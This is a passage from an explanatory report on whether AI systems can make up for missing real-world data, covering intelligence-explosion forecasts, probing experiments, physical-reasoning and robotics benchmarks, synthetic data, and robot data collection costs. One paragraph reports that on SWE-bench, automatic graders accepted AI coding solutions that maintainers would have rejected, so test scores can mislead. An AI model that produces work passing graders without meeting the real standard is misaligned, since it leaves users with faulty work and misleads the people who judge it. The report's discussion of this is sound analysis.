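AlphaZero and the Transformer also don't show that a system can transfer its skills and still need little data. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself at enormous speed, which it couldn't do with patients or customers. Transformers work on many kinds of data but usually need a lot of each. Of the three, only the brain is general and learns from little data, and it evolved in bodies that had to survive in the physical world. Its later success with string theory shows transfer from physical life to abstract thought, but the forecast needs transfer in the opposite direction. Forethought's best reply is that developers can measure transfer and select for it, which evolution did not do.

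Reed argues that sample efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company could tell from its data which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Some information doesn't exist until customers or voters make their choices, so no simulation could supply it. But Forethought also expects AI to learn most jobs from real-world data collected after the explosion, which it thinks would take months. An efficient enough learner could join a drone workshop knowing little about drones and learn from the first few crashes, as an engineer would.

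His doubts about how AI researchers would choose the learner are harder to answer. Inside a data centre, they would have to judge candidates mainly by test scores, which can be misleading. On SWE-bench, a popular coding test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accepted. The researchers might therefore choose a learner that does well on tests and only later discover that it learns badly in real workplaces. Testing on real tasks from the start would reduce this risk, but those tests would take as long as the tasks themselves.

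### What has happened and what is still a prediction

The arguments rest on steps with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Status in December 2026 | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text produces abilities that nobody trained for separately | Observed | GPT-3 and later models |
| Agents produce useful experience where a computer can check the result | Observed | AlphaProof |
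| Agents learn open-ended real-world work in the same way | Predicted | They can already operate computers |
| AI matches human researchers across AI research | Predicted | AI already does some of the work |
| Progress then accelerates without much more hardware | Predicted | Past improvements in software |
| AI designs a learner as sample-efficient as a person | Predicted | The human brain |
| That learner succeeds at real-world jobs | Predicted | AlphaZero, the Transformer and the brain |

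The last four steps depend on one another. In Forethought's account, automated researchers design the efficient learner, so if missing data delays the automation of AI research, it also delays that learner and everything AI would learn with it, unless human researchers design one first. Forecasters therefore can't dismiss a shortage of data about AI research by pointing to a future learner that will need very little data.

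An intelligence explosion is supposed to produce sample-efficient AI, but it may need such AI first. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that an explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. Research taste has to keep up as a field changes, which requires learning quickly from a few new results.

Forethought's partial answer is that when AI first matches human researchers, people could still do the parts of the job for which there is little data. Without people, AI could manage by checking its work constantly and thinking for very long periods, and make up the lost time elsewhere. This explains how AI could match a human research team while learning less efficiently, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating once the field had moved on to new techniques, where Forethought itself expects AI to struggle. Reed told Transformer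 that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms than at other work. Davidson, like Kokotajlo before him, was confident that enough money would overcome the shortage of data. If Reed and the newsletter's reader are right, human researchers will have to develop the first efficient learner. LeCun, Silver and Sutton have all started companies to look for better ways for machines to learn.

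## What AI has learned without direct experience of the world

Branwen argued that a model has to learn about the world to predict text well. DiSanto and LeCun doubt that text contains enough information about the world for that. Researchers can test this by looking inside trained models and giving them problems about physical things. They have run similar tests on models that learn from video or partly from their own attempts.

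### Maps and board games inside language models

As a language model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Nobody can tell what these numbers mean by looking at them, so researchers train a second, much simpler program, called a probe, to interpret them. Suppose they want to know whether a model has worked out where cities are. They feed it the names of several hundred cities, record its activations for each one, and look for a single set of weights that turns activations into latitudes:

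latitude ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h*s are a city's activations, and the *w*s and *b* are the same for every city. The researchers then test these weights on cities they left out of the fitting. If the predicted latitudes are roughly right, the activations must contain the information, because such a simple formula couldn't otherwise give the location of a city that wasn't used to fit it.

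Kenneth Li and colleagues made the technique well known in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using a probe, they could identify from the model's activations which squares were empty and which player held the others. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. A network can contain information without using it, so they also altered the activations until the probe indicated that a disc had changed colour. The model then started to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

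In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Meta's Llama 2 language models. They recovered the approximate coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the approximate dates of news headlines and famous people's deaths.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks we can learn little about physics from the Othello result. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he points out that a list of Othello moves is enough to work out the whole board, but he sees no reason to think that a description in words is enough to work out the state of the physical world. Two people can play Othello with only pen and paper, which isn't possible for a physical task such as sweeping a floor. This matters to his forecast because he thinks an AGI should be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook.

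Spiegel also doubts that models learn how a world works when a shortcut predicts the next word just as well. Othello-GPT relied partly on rules of thumb that aren't always true. One was that square B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves, although somebody may have played B4 later. He suspects that language models similarly learn that an apple can be "in" a fridge but a fridge can't be "in" an apple, as if this were a rule of grammar, without learning how big either is.

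The maps are harder to dismiss, because cities are part of the physical world. However, people often write down where cities are but rarely how hard to squeeze a wet sponge.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured which parts of a concept a model picks up. They took about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings were fairly abstract, such as how exciting a thing is. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they experience it with the torso. The researchers asked four models for the same ratings: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less closely than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often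 they found no evidence of this:

| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worse on ratings that depended more on the body, as DiSanto would expect. But GPT-4 matched people on most sensory features, while the other three models matched them on none. GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that this training was associated with closer agreement with people about visual features and even touch. Images may therefore supply some of what text leaves out, although GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at most other things.

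All four models are now well out of date. The ratings also measure what a model can report about human experience, not its physical skill. A robot could pick a flower even if it badly misjudged how much people associate flowers with their torsos.

### Physical reasoning in 2026

If language models rely on rules of thumb, they should do well on familiar problems and badly when a small physical detail reverses the outcome. The evidence from 2026 fits this prediction fairly well, at least when models have to answer without tools.

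Current models are good at textbook problems. GPT-6 Astra correctly answers about 90% of the university-level questions in *Physics* (2025), including 89% of those on classical mechanics.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested the second half of the prediction by showing 30 models still pictures of cartoon chain reactions. Somebody pushes a ball, which may roll off a ledge, knock over dominoes or tip a spiked seesaw, and the model has to predict which people in the picture will die. The pictures come in pairs with one small difference. In one pair, the counterweight on a seesaw is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 in the second, which is just enough to stop the spikes from coming down on the person underneath.

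A model that ignores the difference between the two pictures will be right about that person half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 61% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted everybody's fate correctly in both pictures for 16% of pairs, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 39%. The four Claude models that did the full test gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half the pairs. Those answers described a believable chain reaction but didn't account for how the difference changed its ending.

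Ferrara then gave the models hints. Pointing out which part of the scene to consider usually helped the Claude models only a little. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates also made little difference, so misreading the picture doesn't explain most of the mistakes. But when the hint gave the calculation that decides the outcome and the numbers for it, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the crucial person 85% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 80%. The models could usually apply the physics once they had the right quantity, but they often failed to work out that quantity.

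It is hard to say how much a lack of experience is to blame. Some of the numbers in the last hint, such as the speed of a ball, can't be seen in a still picture, and Ferrara didn't test how well people do. The models also couldn't write and run a program, which they can do in ordinary use. So the test shows that reading a great deal of physics hasn't taught them to predict reliably what will happen next without running a program. An AI system that could build a small simulation might do much better.

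Models do surprisingly well when they can act and see the results. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2026) tests them on simulated 3D puzzles, such as steering an awkwardly shaped object through holes in a series of walls, or extending a toy-brick crane without toppling it. The model gets pictures but no coordinates. It can move the camera, and it must specify how far to move or turn the object. If the object hits something, it stops, and the model gets a picture of the collision. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the 44 hardest puzzles, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%, while seven other models averaged 26%.

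To find out what was holding back the top three, Shi and colleagues gave them a correct plan for some of the puzzles. Their average score rose from 65 to 80 out of 100, but they still hit something about five times per puzzle. When they were also given exact positions, they scored 97 and hit something only about once every two puzzles. Their main weakness was judging exact positions from pictures.

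These models had no bodies, so the result is evidence against the idea that spatial reasoning requires one. But they may have practised on similar puzzles during training, in which case simulated experience helped them, in addition to text. The simulator also paused while a model was thinking, which doesn't happen in real work such as repairing a burst pipe.

Skill at one spatial task doesn't guarantee skill at another. In *HumanPhys* (2026), a test of how well models perceive people in videos, models that specialised in coarse 3D geometry beat the leading general models at tracking whole-body movement. But the specialised models scored close to the minimum on gaze direction and blinks. More data about the positions of large objects wouldn't necessarily fill this gap in coverage.

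### Learning from video

LeCun thinks video can supply much of what text lacks. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-authored at Meta, tested this with a system trained in two stages.

In the first stage, a network trained on more than 1 million hours of internet video. It used LeCun's JEPA method to predict abstract summaries of hidden parts of each clip from the rest. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point, and making the network about three times larger added another 1.5 points. In a separate comparison, filtering the largest video collection improved accuracy by 1.4 points.

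A video doesn't record which commands would make a robot produce the same movement. So in the second stage, the researchers kept the first network fixed and trained another on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included the position of the arm's gripper in each frame, but no labels for what the operator was trying to do or whether they succeeded. The second network learned to predict how the summary of a scene would change after a given movement.

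To make the arm do something, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the desired result. The system then looked for the movement *a* with the smallest value of

| predicted summary of the scene after *a* − summary of the photograph |

It started with 800 possible movements, predicted the result of each, and picked the most promising ones. It then generated 800 more like them and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. The arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again. Planning each movement took 16 seconds.

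The team tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements and had learned from more than a million recordings:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach a position while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
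| Reach a position while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that watching can replace much of a robot's own practice, at least for simple movements on a table. V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo on every task except reaching, with far less robot data. But each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. For the last two tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. The first showed the robot already holding the object, so the system didn't have to work out that it should pick the object up first.

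*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) improved V-JEPA 2's first network and raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) built on this with a much larger second network of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,692 hours of robot recordings, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. Given only a photograph of the desired result, a robot using the largest model succeeded at grasping an object 67% of the time, at lifting one 50%, and at picking one up and placing it 27%.

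The newer system had no photographs of the intermediate steps, so the last figure doesn't mean that it is worse than V-JEPA 2. Still, a hundred times more robot data has not made simple tabletop tasks reliable.

Zholus and colleagues also found a scaling law for how well their models predict what a robot's camera will see:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the computing power used for training, and *A*, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power was used. A curve fitted to the smaller models accurately predicted the errors of the two largest, which had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

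These results give both sides some support. In simulation, models trained on the same recordings gained physical skills as training computation grew. They learned to move the arm at about 10^20 FLOP, to get round an obstacle at about 10^21, and to push an object towards a target at about 10^22. But the largest models were already close to the floor *E*, so more computing power alone would improve prediction only slightly. Training models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and using some sharper images, lowered that floor without new recordings.

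Another robot model in the same tests, π0.5, had a clearer problem with the coverage of its training data. It takes written instructions. It picked up and placed objects 53% of the time but never succeeded when asked to lift one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is too rare in its training recordings.

A video model that predicts events as accurately as people do may still have learned something different. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), V-JEPA 2 correctly predicted the outcomes of physical events in videos 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. But it disagreed with people on 26.4% of its answers, whereas people disagreed with one another on 4.8%. Video models did better than people on objects linked together and about ten percentage points worse on dominoes. The study suggests that the models rely more on statistical patterns in a scene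 than on working out step by step what will happen. If so, their average score is a poor guide to their performance in unfamiliar situations, where those patterns may not hold.

### Generated data and the need for a checker

Developers can also let a model produce its own training data, as they do in training environments. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem only 2% of the time. If it makes 128 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

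1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 92%

An automatic checker picks out the model's correct attempts, and the model learns from them. Its success rate might then rise from 2% to 10%, which makes the next round quicker and brings harder problems within reach. The checker supplies information the model didn't have about which of its attempts were right. Without a checker, the developer would be training the model on answers of which 98% were wrong.

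When each model learns only from the unchecked output of the last, errors also build up and the output becomes narrower, with rare facts disappearing first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of the next thousand sentences it generates contains the fact. A second model trained only on those sentences could not learn it.

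Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" and demonstrated it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

Developers don't have to train this way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse when generated data was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. This is much closer to normal practice. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, mixed synthetic and human text. Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep the human data, and doesn't show that synthetic data is useless. But keeping the human data only prevents collapse. Generating more text won't teach a model a skill that is missing from the human data if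 nobody can check the model's attempts at it. This limits how far synthetic data can help once developers have used up the stock of human text.

Combining generated attempts with automatic checking has achieved the most in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow with a smooth force acting on it can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

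Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents also proved the "dying percolation conjecture" in 2026. The conjecture concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, water can spread infinitely far through the grid. The proof shows that water cannot do this at exactly the critical probability, for grids in two or more dimensions.

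Both proofs are written in a form that a computer can check line by line. A checker can help during training, as it did for AlphaProof, and during the search for a proof, when it lets agents discard thousands of wrong ideas without asking a mathematician. The agents started with a large stock of human mathematics, but nobody had written down these proofs before, so they are good evidence that a model can do more than repeat what is in its data.

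The Navier–Stokes proof also required no measurements of water, because it is about the equations and can be checked using only them and the rules of logic. It would take an experiment to settle whether real water follows the equations at extreme speeds.

Theoretical physics shares some of these advantages. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. One was to repeat a published paper's five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions. This required understanding the paper, adapting its equations, and writing a program to solve them. With web access and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions.

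Most of the knowledge required seems to have come from records. GPT-6 Astra still got 46 right without web access, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Calculation could also replace observation in some cases. One problem asked about disturbances in air or water flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution was to simulate the flow, which works because people already know the equations for it.

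GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for the equation behind a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The task is somewhat like discovering a law from observations, which is harder than applying a known one. But we can't conclude much from a single question, particularly since Chandra and colleagues admit its wording was slightly tricky.

Chandra and colleagues have a better explanation for why AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Before there is anything to calculate, someone has to build a theory of the world, decide what to ask of it, and turn that into a problem that can be solved. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and they suggest new problems that physicists find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues have no measurements to support this, but their account is similar to Forethought's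 expectation that data on research taste will be scarce in AI research. It may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, while a program can check the answer to a calculation in seconds.

Records and generated data have replaced direct experience most successfully in mathematics and well-defined physics calculations, where answers are easy to check and no new measurements are needed. The best models can also solve most simulated spatial puzzles if they can reason at length before answering. Training on video seems to have reduced the practice robots need for simple movements, but robots trained this way still fail to grasp an object about a third of the time. Nobody has yet shown that these substitutes are enough for skilled manual work in unfamiliar places, or for research that depends on new measurements.

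## Whether the missing data can be collected

Kokotajlo and Davidson both argued that developers can buy the data they lack. Robotics is a good test of this claim because robot developers began with very little data and have collected far more since 2025. Office work is a different kind of test because millions of people already do it on computers, but their employers control the records.

### The 100,000-year gap

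*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) contains the best-known estimate of the shortage. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings from remote-controlled robots contained about one year of data, which many people and robots working at once had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he concluded, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

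He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word and 240 words a minute, reading them would take

15.1 × 10^12 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 240 ≈ 4.8 × 10^10 minutes ≈ 92,000 years

So the 100,000 years are years of reading without sleep.

A year of reading and a year of handling things are hard to compare, though. A person reading takes in less than 100 kilobytes of text an hour, whereas the eyes take in about 7 gigabytes an hour by LeCun's figures. Children also become fairly good with their hands within the 16,000 waking hours LeCun counts. In a UC Berkeley News interview that also appeared as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said robots will probably need more data than chatbots because physical work is more complex. He gave no calculation for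 that, so his figure is better read as a warning about scale than as a known requirement.

His point about the kind of data is more solid. A robot has to decide how to move each joint, so its training data must pair what the camera saw with the commands that went to the motors. Goldberg considers three ways to get such pairs:

- In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records both halves. Eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data.
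- A simulator supplies both halves cheaply. This works for walking and even backflips, but it often fails for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But nobody can reliably recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.

Goldberg's remedy is "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers would combine learned components with older methods based on geometry and physics, which they can test and repair one at a time. That could make a robot reliable enough for one narrow job that customers will pay for. Its makers could then use the data it recorded on the job to teach it a similar one. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has done this with machines that sort parcels. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, but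 in four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data.

That is far more than anyone had collected by teleoperation. But all 22 years of data involve parcels, so they add much more to quantity than to coverage. Goldberg accepts that systems trained purely on data will eventually win. In the UC Berkeley News interview, he said he didn't expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons or butlers even within ten years.

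### What developers have recorded since

Most developers have tried a method that Goldberg didn't list, which is to equip people so that their movements can stand in for a robot's. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes more than 100,000 hours of recordings made this way. People wearing cameras used handheld grippers to carry out tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices. Because a robot can hold the same sort of gripper, it can use the recorded path of a person's gripper to work out where to move its own. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) found that careful recordings of this kind can replace teleoperation for teaching a robot a particular task.

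Others use first-person video of bare hands. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of such video. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) released 50,000 hours for anyone to use. Most of that came from *HumanNet* (2026), a million-hour collection of video of people filmed from various viewpoints.

A million hours is about 114 years, or the waking hours of some 60 children from birth to age four. Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 877 million hours, so Dyna's collection is still nearly 900 times too small.

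| Recordings | What they show | Hours | Years, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set Goldberg counted in 2025 | Robots | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Training data for LingBot, a robot model | Robots | 20,000 | 2 |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | People's hands | 50,000 | 6 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | People with grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting parcels | about 190,000 | 22 |
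| Dyna-2 | People's hands | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's comparison | Text and images | 877 million | 100,000 |

Nearly all the growth is in recordings of people. Apart from Ambi's parcel data, the robot recordings in the table have only about doubled, and the newer projects still depend on robot data. Xiaomi needed over 7,200 hours of recordings from its own robots to adapt its model to real machines. So whether the gap is closing depends on how well recordings of people can replace recordings of robots.

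Ma and colleagues reduce each moment of a video to 16 numbers, eight for each hand. Three give the wrist's position, four its orientation, and one says how far open a robot's gripper would be. They calculate that last number from the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

openness = (*d* − *d* when closed) ÷ (*d* when open − *d* when closed)

It runs from 0 to 1. The model then learns to predict both the next few frames of video and these numbers.

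Video is much more useful for training robots when it is paired with hand movements, which supports Goldberg's point. Ma and colleagues pretrained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video, then trained both on a simulated robot. The model that had learned only to predict the video succeeded 13% of the time against unfamiliar backgrounds. The model that had also learned to predict hand movements for about half of the video succeeded 35% of the time. So the 35,000 years of video on YouTube are much less useful for training robots than their length suggests, unless software can work out the hand movements. Such software has improved enough to estimate most of the hand positions in the 50,000 hours from ordinary internet video.

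It is still unclear how many hours of human video are worth one hour of robot data. In *HumanNet*'s test, 1,000 hours of egocentric video roughly matched 100 hours of robot data, but Ma and colleagues found that 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) also reports that human video can do better than the same amount of robot data. Part of the explanation may be that human video covers more places and tasks, which matters more as datasets grow. When Ma and colleagues tested in unfamiliar scenes, robot data did slightly better than human video at 100 hours but worse from 500 hours upwards.

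### What more hours have bought

Several teams have now measured scaling curves for this kind of data, and the curves have a similar shape. Ma and colleagues fit theirs with

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(hours)

which means that each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points. They gave a simulated two-armed robot 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks in a tidy scene, then tested it in that scene and in altered ones. In the tidy scene, pretraining made almost no difference, and the robot succeeded 87–89% of the time. In altered scenes, it made a large one:

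| Hours of human video | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The last column rises by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in hours between 100 and 50,000. If that continued, closing the gap to Goldberg's 877 million hours would raise the robot's success rate to only about 77%.

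Changing the method did more than that, and much sooner. Using the same 50,000 hours, Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras and a further stage of training on human video, and doubled the steps of robot training. Success in the hardest setting rose from 43% to 69%. A different version, trained on robot and human data together and also able to follow a picture of the desired result, reached 85%. Success also rose faster when the researchers added new tasks and places along with new hours than when they added hours alone.

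Dyna tested the widest range of dataset sizes. According to topicqueue's newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 real-robot tasks was 20% after pretraining on 1,000 hours, 28% on 10,000, 45% on 100,000 and 53% on a million. The average hides a sudden change on one task. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining data, but did it 90% of the time with a million. Nobody would have predicted this from the first three results. topicqueue also warns that the company's headline improvement, from 20% to 80–90%, comes from one manufacturing task. Dyna designed and scored the tests itself and hasn't released the model.

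To save computing power, Xiaomi measured its scaling curve on about 20,000 hours of gripper data rather than the 100,000 in its headline figure. The team tested the robot on four household chores it had practised, such as putting away shoes, in places it had never seen. It succeeded 26% of the time with none of the gripper data, 53% with an eighth of the 20,000 hours, 69% with half and 75% with all. NVIDIA's EgoScale project found steady gains between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, and *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, reports no levelling off at about 53,000.

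Results are much worse when the task and the surroundings are both new. Ma and colleagues tested models on a real robot, using 20 tasks the models had not been specifically trained to do. A model pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20% of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 difficult simulated tasks, Ma and colleagues' model and the Xiaomi model each succeeded about 14% of the time, even after training on demonstrations of most of the tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute much of their low score to their model's design, which has no special provision for the memory or arithmetic that some of the tasks require.

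Dyna reports that at a customer's site that was new to the robot, 87% of the robot's work passed the customer's quality standard, compared with 46% for the company's previous model. But Dyna trained the two models on matched data for that comparison, so the improvement seems to come from the new design and doesn't show the effect of a million hours of data.

The most practical benefit so far is that robots need fewer demonstrations. Against new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five robot demonstrations of each task than a model without that video did after 50. Xiaomi's robot learned four new jobs, including refilling a printer, from an average of under ten hours of demonstrations each, and succeeded 75% of the time. On its project page, Xiaomi Robotics reports that about four times as many demonstrations raised the average to 85%, though success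 at refilling the printer fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one attempt, since each task was tried only ten times.

### What closing the gap would cost

Reported prices in China are about 100 yuan to record an hour of this kind of data and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare it for training. At seven yuan to the dollar, that comes to roughly $85–115 an hour, so a million hours costs about $100 million. For Goldberg's 877 million hours, the bill is

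877 million × 600 to 800 yuan ≈ 530 to 700 billion yuan ≈ $75 to $100 billion

This would be a large expense for a robotics company but not for the AI industry. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives spending plans for the year that add up to about $740 billion at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Collecting all the missing data would be a one-time cost of between a tenth and a seventh of that. The labour is available too. About 440,000 people could finish in a year if each recorded 2,000 hours.

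The estimate could be too high or too low. Preparation makes up more than four-fifths of the price, and software is taking over some of that work. Xiaomi used an AI model to write descriptions for its 100,000 hours in about two weeks. But some recorded hours are unusable. Ma and colleagues started with 104,000 hours and kept 50,000, after removing clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened. At that rate, a buyer would pay about twice as much per usable hour. Prices might also rise if somebody tried to hire 440,000 people at once, particularly to record unusual jobs rather than more laundry.

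Kokotajlo was right that money can buy a lot of data, but the scaling curves suggest that a developer would be unwise to spend $100 billion on more recordings of the same kind, because better methods have produced larger gains for far less money.

### What the recordings leave out

Paying for more hours of video doesn't help if none of them contain the missing information. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a limit in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*. They trained models to predict a video from its first frame and a record of how the person moved. They compared the predicted positions and shapes of the hands and the objects they held with the real ones. A perfect match would score 1, but tracking errors limit the achievable score to about 0.9.

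The models soon became good at predicting hands. To study objects separately, Dong and colleagues gave the models a drawing of the person's hands and arms in every frame, so the models no longer had to predict where the hands would be. Increasing the amount of video from 300 hours to 30,000 then raised the score for objects by only 0.09, to 0.53. The fitted curve levels off at 0.57, compared with 0.80 for hands. In one example, the hands are almost exactly where they should be, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

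Quadrupling the model's size raised the limit for objects by 0.03. At that rate, matching the limit for hands would take about six more quadruplings, or a model about 4,000 times larger still. The only change to the training method that helped was putting more emphasis on the moving parts of the picture, and the gain was slight.

Dong and colleagues think part of the reason is that the camera can't record what matters most. How a thing moves when pushed depends on its weight, friction and stiffness. The hand covers the point of contact, and force is never visible. More video would leave out the same things. Still, their models had to predict 16 frames from a single picture, whereas a robot can look again after every movement and correct itself. They also tested only models that generate the future frame by frame, so a system like V-JEPA 2, which predicts abstract summaries, might do better.

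Developers can pay for touch sensors in future recordings, and some are already training models on touch as well as video. But nobody can measure the forces in the million hours already recorded. Simulators represent force, but not very accurately. The newsletter that checked Dyna's claims also describes a comparison of three simulators with real measurements, in which none was accurate across 14 kinds of task. Some of the largest errors involved sudden impacts and fast-moving cloth.

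Converting hand movements into gripper movements also loses information. Ma and colleagues' 16 numbers cover only the wrist and the gap between two fingertips, which is about all that a two-jawed gripper can copy. They leave out the other three fingers, and therefore omit skills such as turning a coin over or holding two screws while tightening a third. Xiaomi avoids the conversion by having people use grippers, but those recordings include only what a gripper can do. Five-fingered robot hands would make more of the recorded hand movement useful. Dyna used about ten minutes of robot data, on top of its million hours of video, to teach a pair of them to twist open a bottle cap.

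### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, has probably applied Goldberg's remedy more extensively than anyone else. Its taxis record data while earning money, people guide them remotely when they need help, and engineers use the data to improve them. By June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, that is 13.5 million hours, or about 1,500 years, far more than any robot in the table.

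Waymo's own analysis of those miles on ordinary roads found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). A robot can therefore do one difficult job better than people with far less than 100,000 years of data. But driving is easier than manual work in one important way. A car has to avoid touching other objects, so contact and friction with them hardly matter.

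Waymo's cars still make mistakes in situations they rarely encounter. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

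A human driver who had never seen such a closure would probably have understood what the patrol cars were for. Waymo's cars might have needed examples, which accumulate slowly when events are rare. If, hypothetically, a car met such a closure once every 50 million miles, the fleet would meet about five in 270 million miles, and doubling its mileage would add only about five more. Engineers can simulate the event or write a rule for it, but only if they think of it first. Rare events are therefore a problem of sample efficiency as much as of collection, because a system that could learn from one example would already have enough data.

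### Recording people at work

For other jobs, Forethought thinks collection would be quick if everybody cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give an AI system 300 years of experience within four months.

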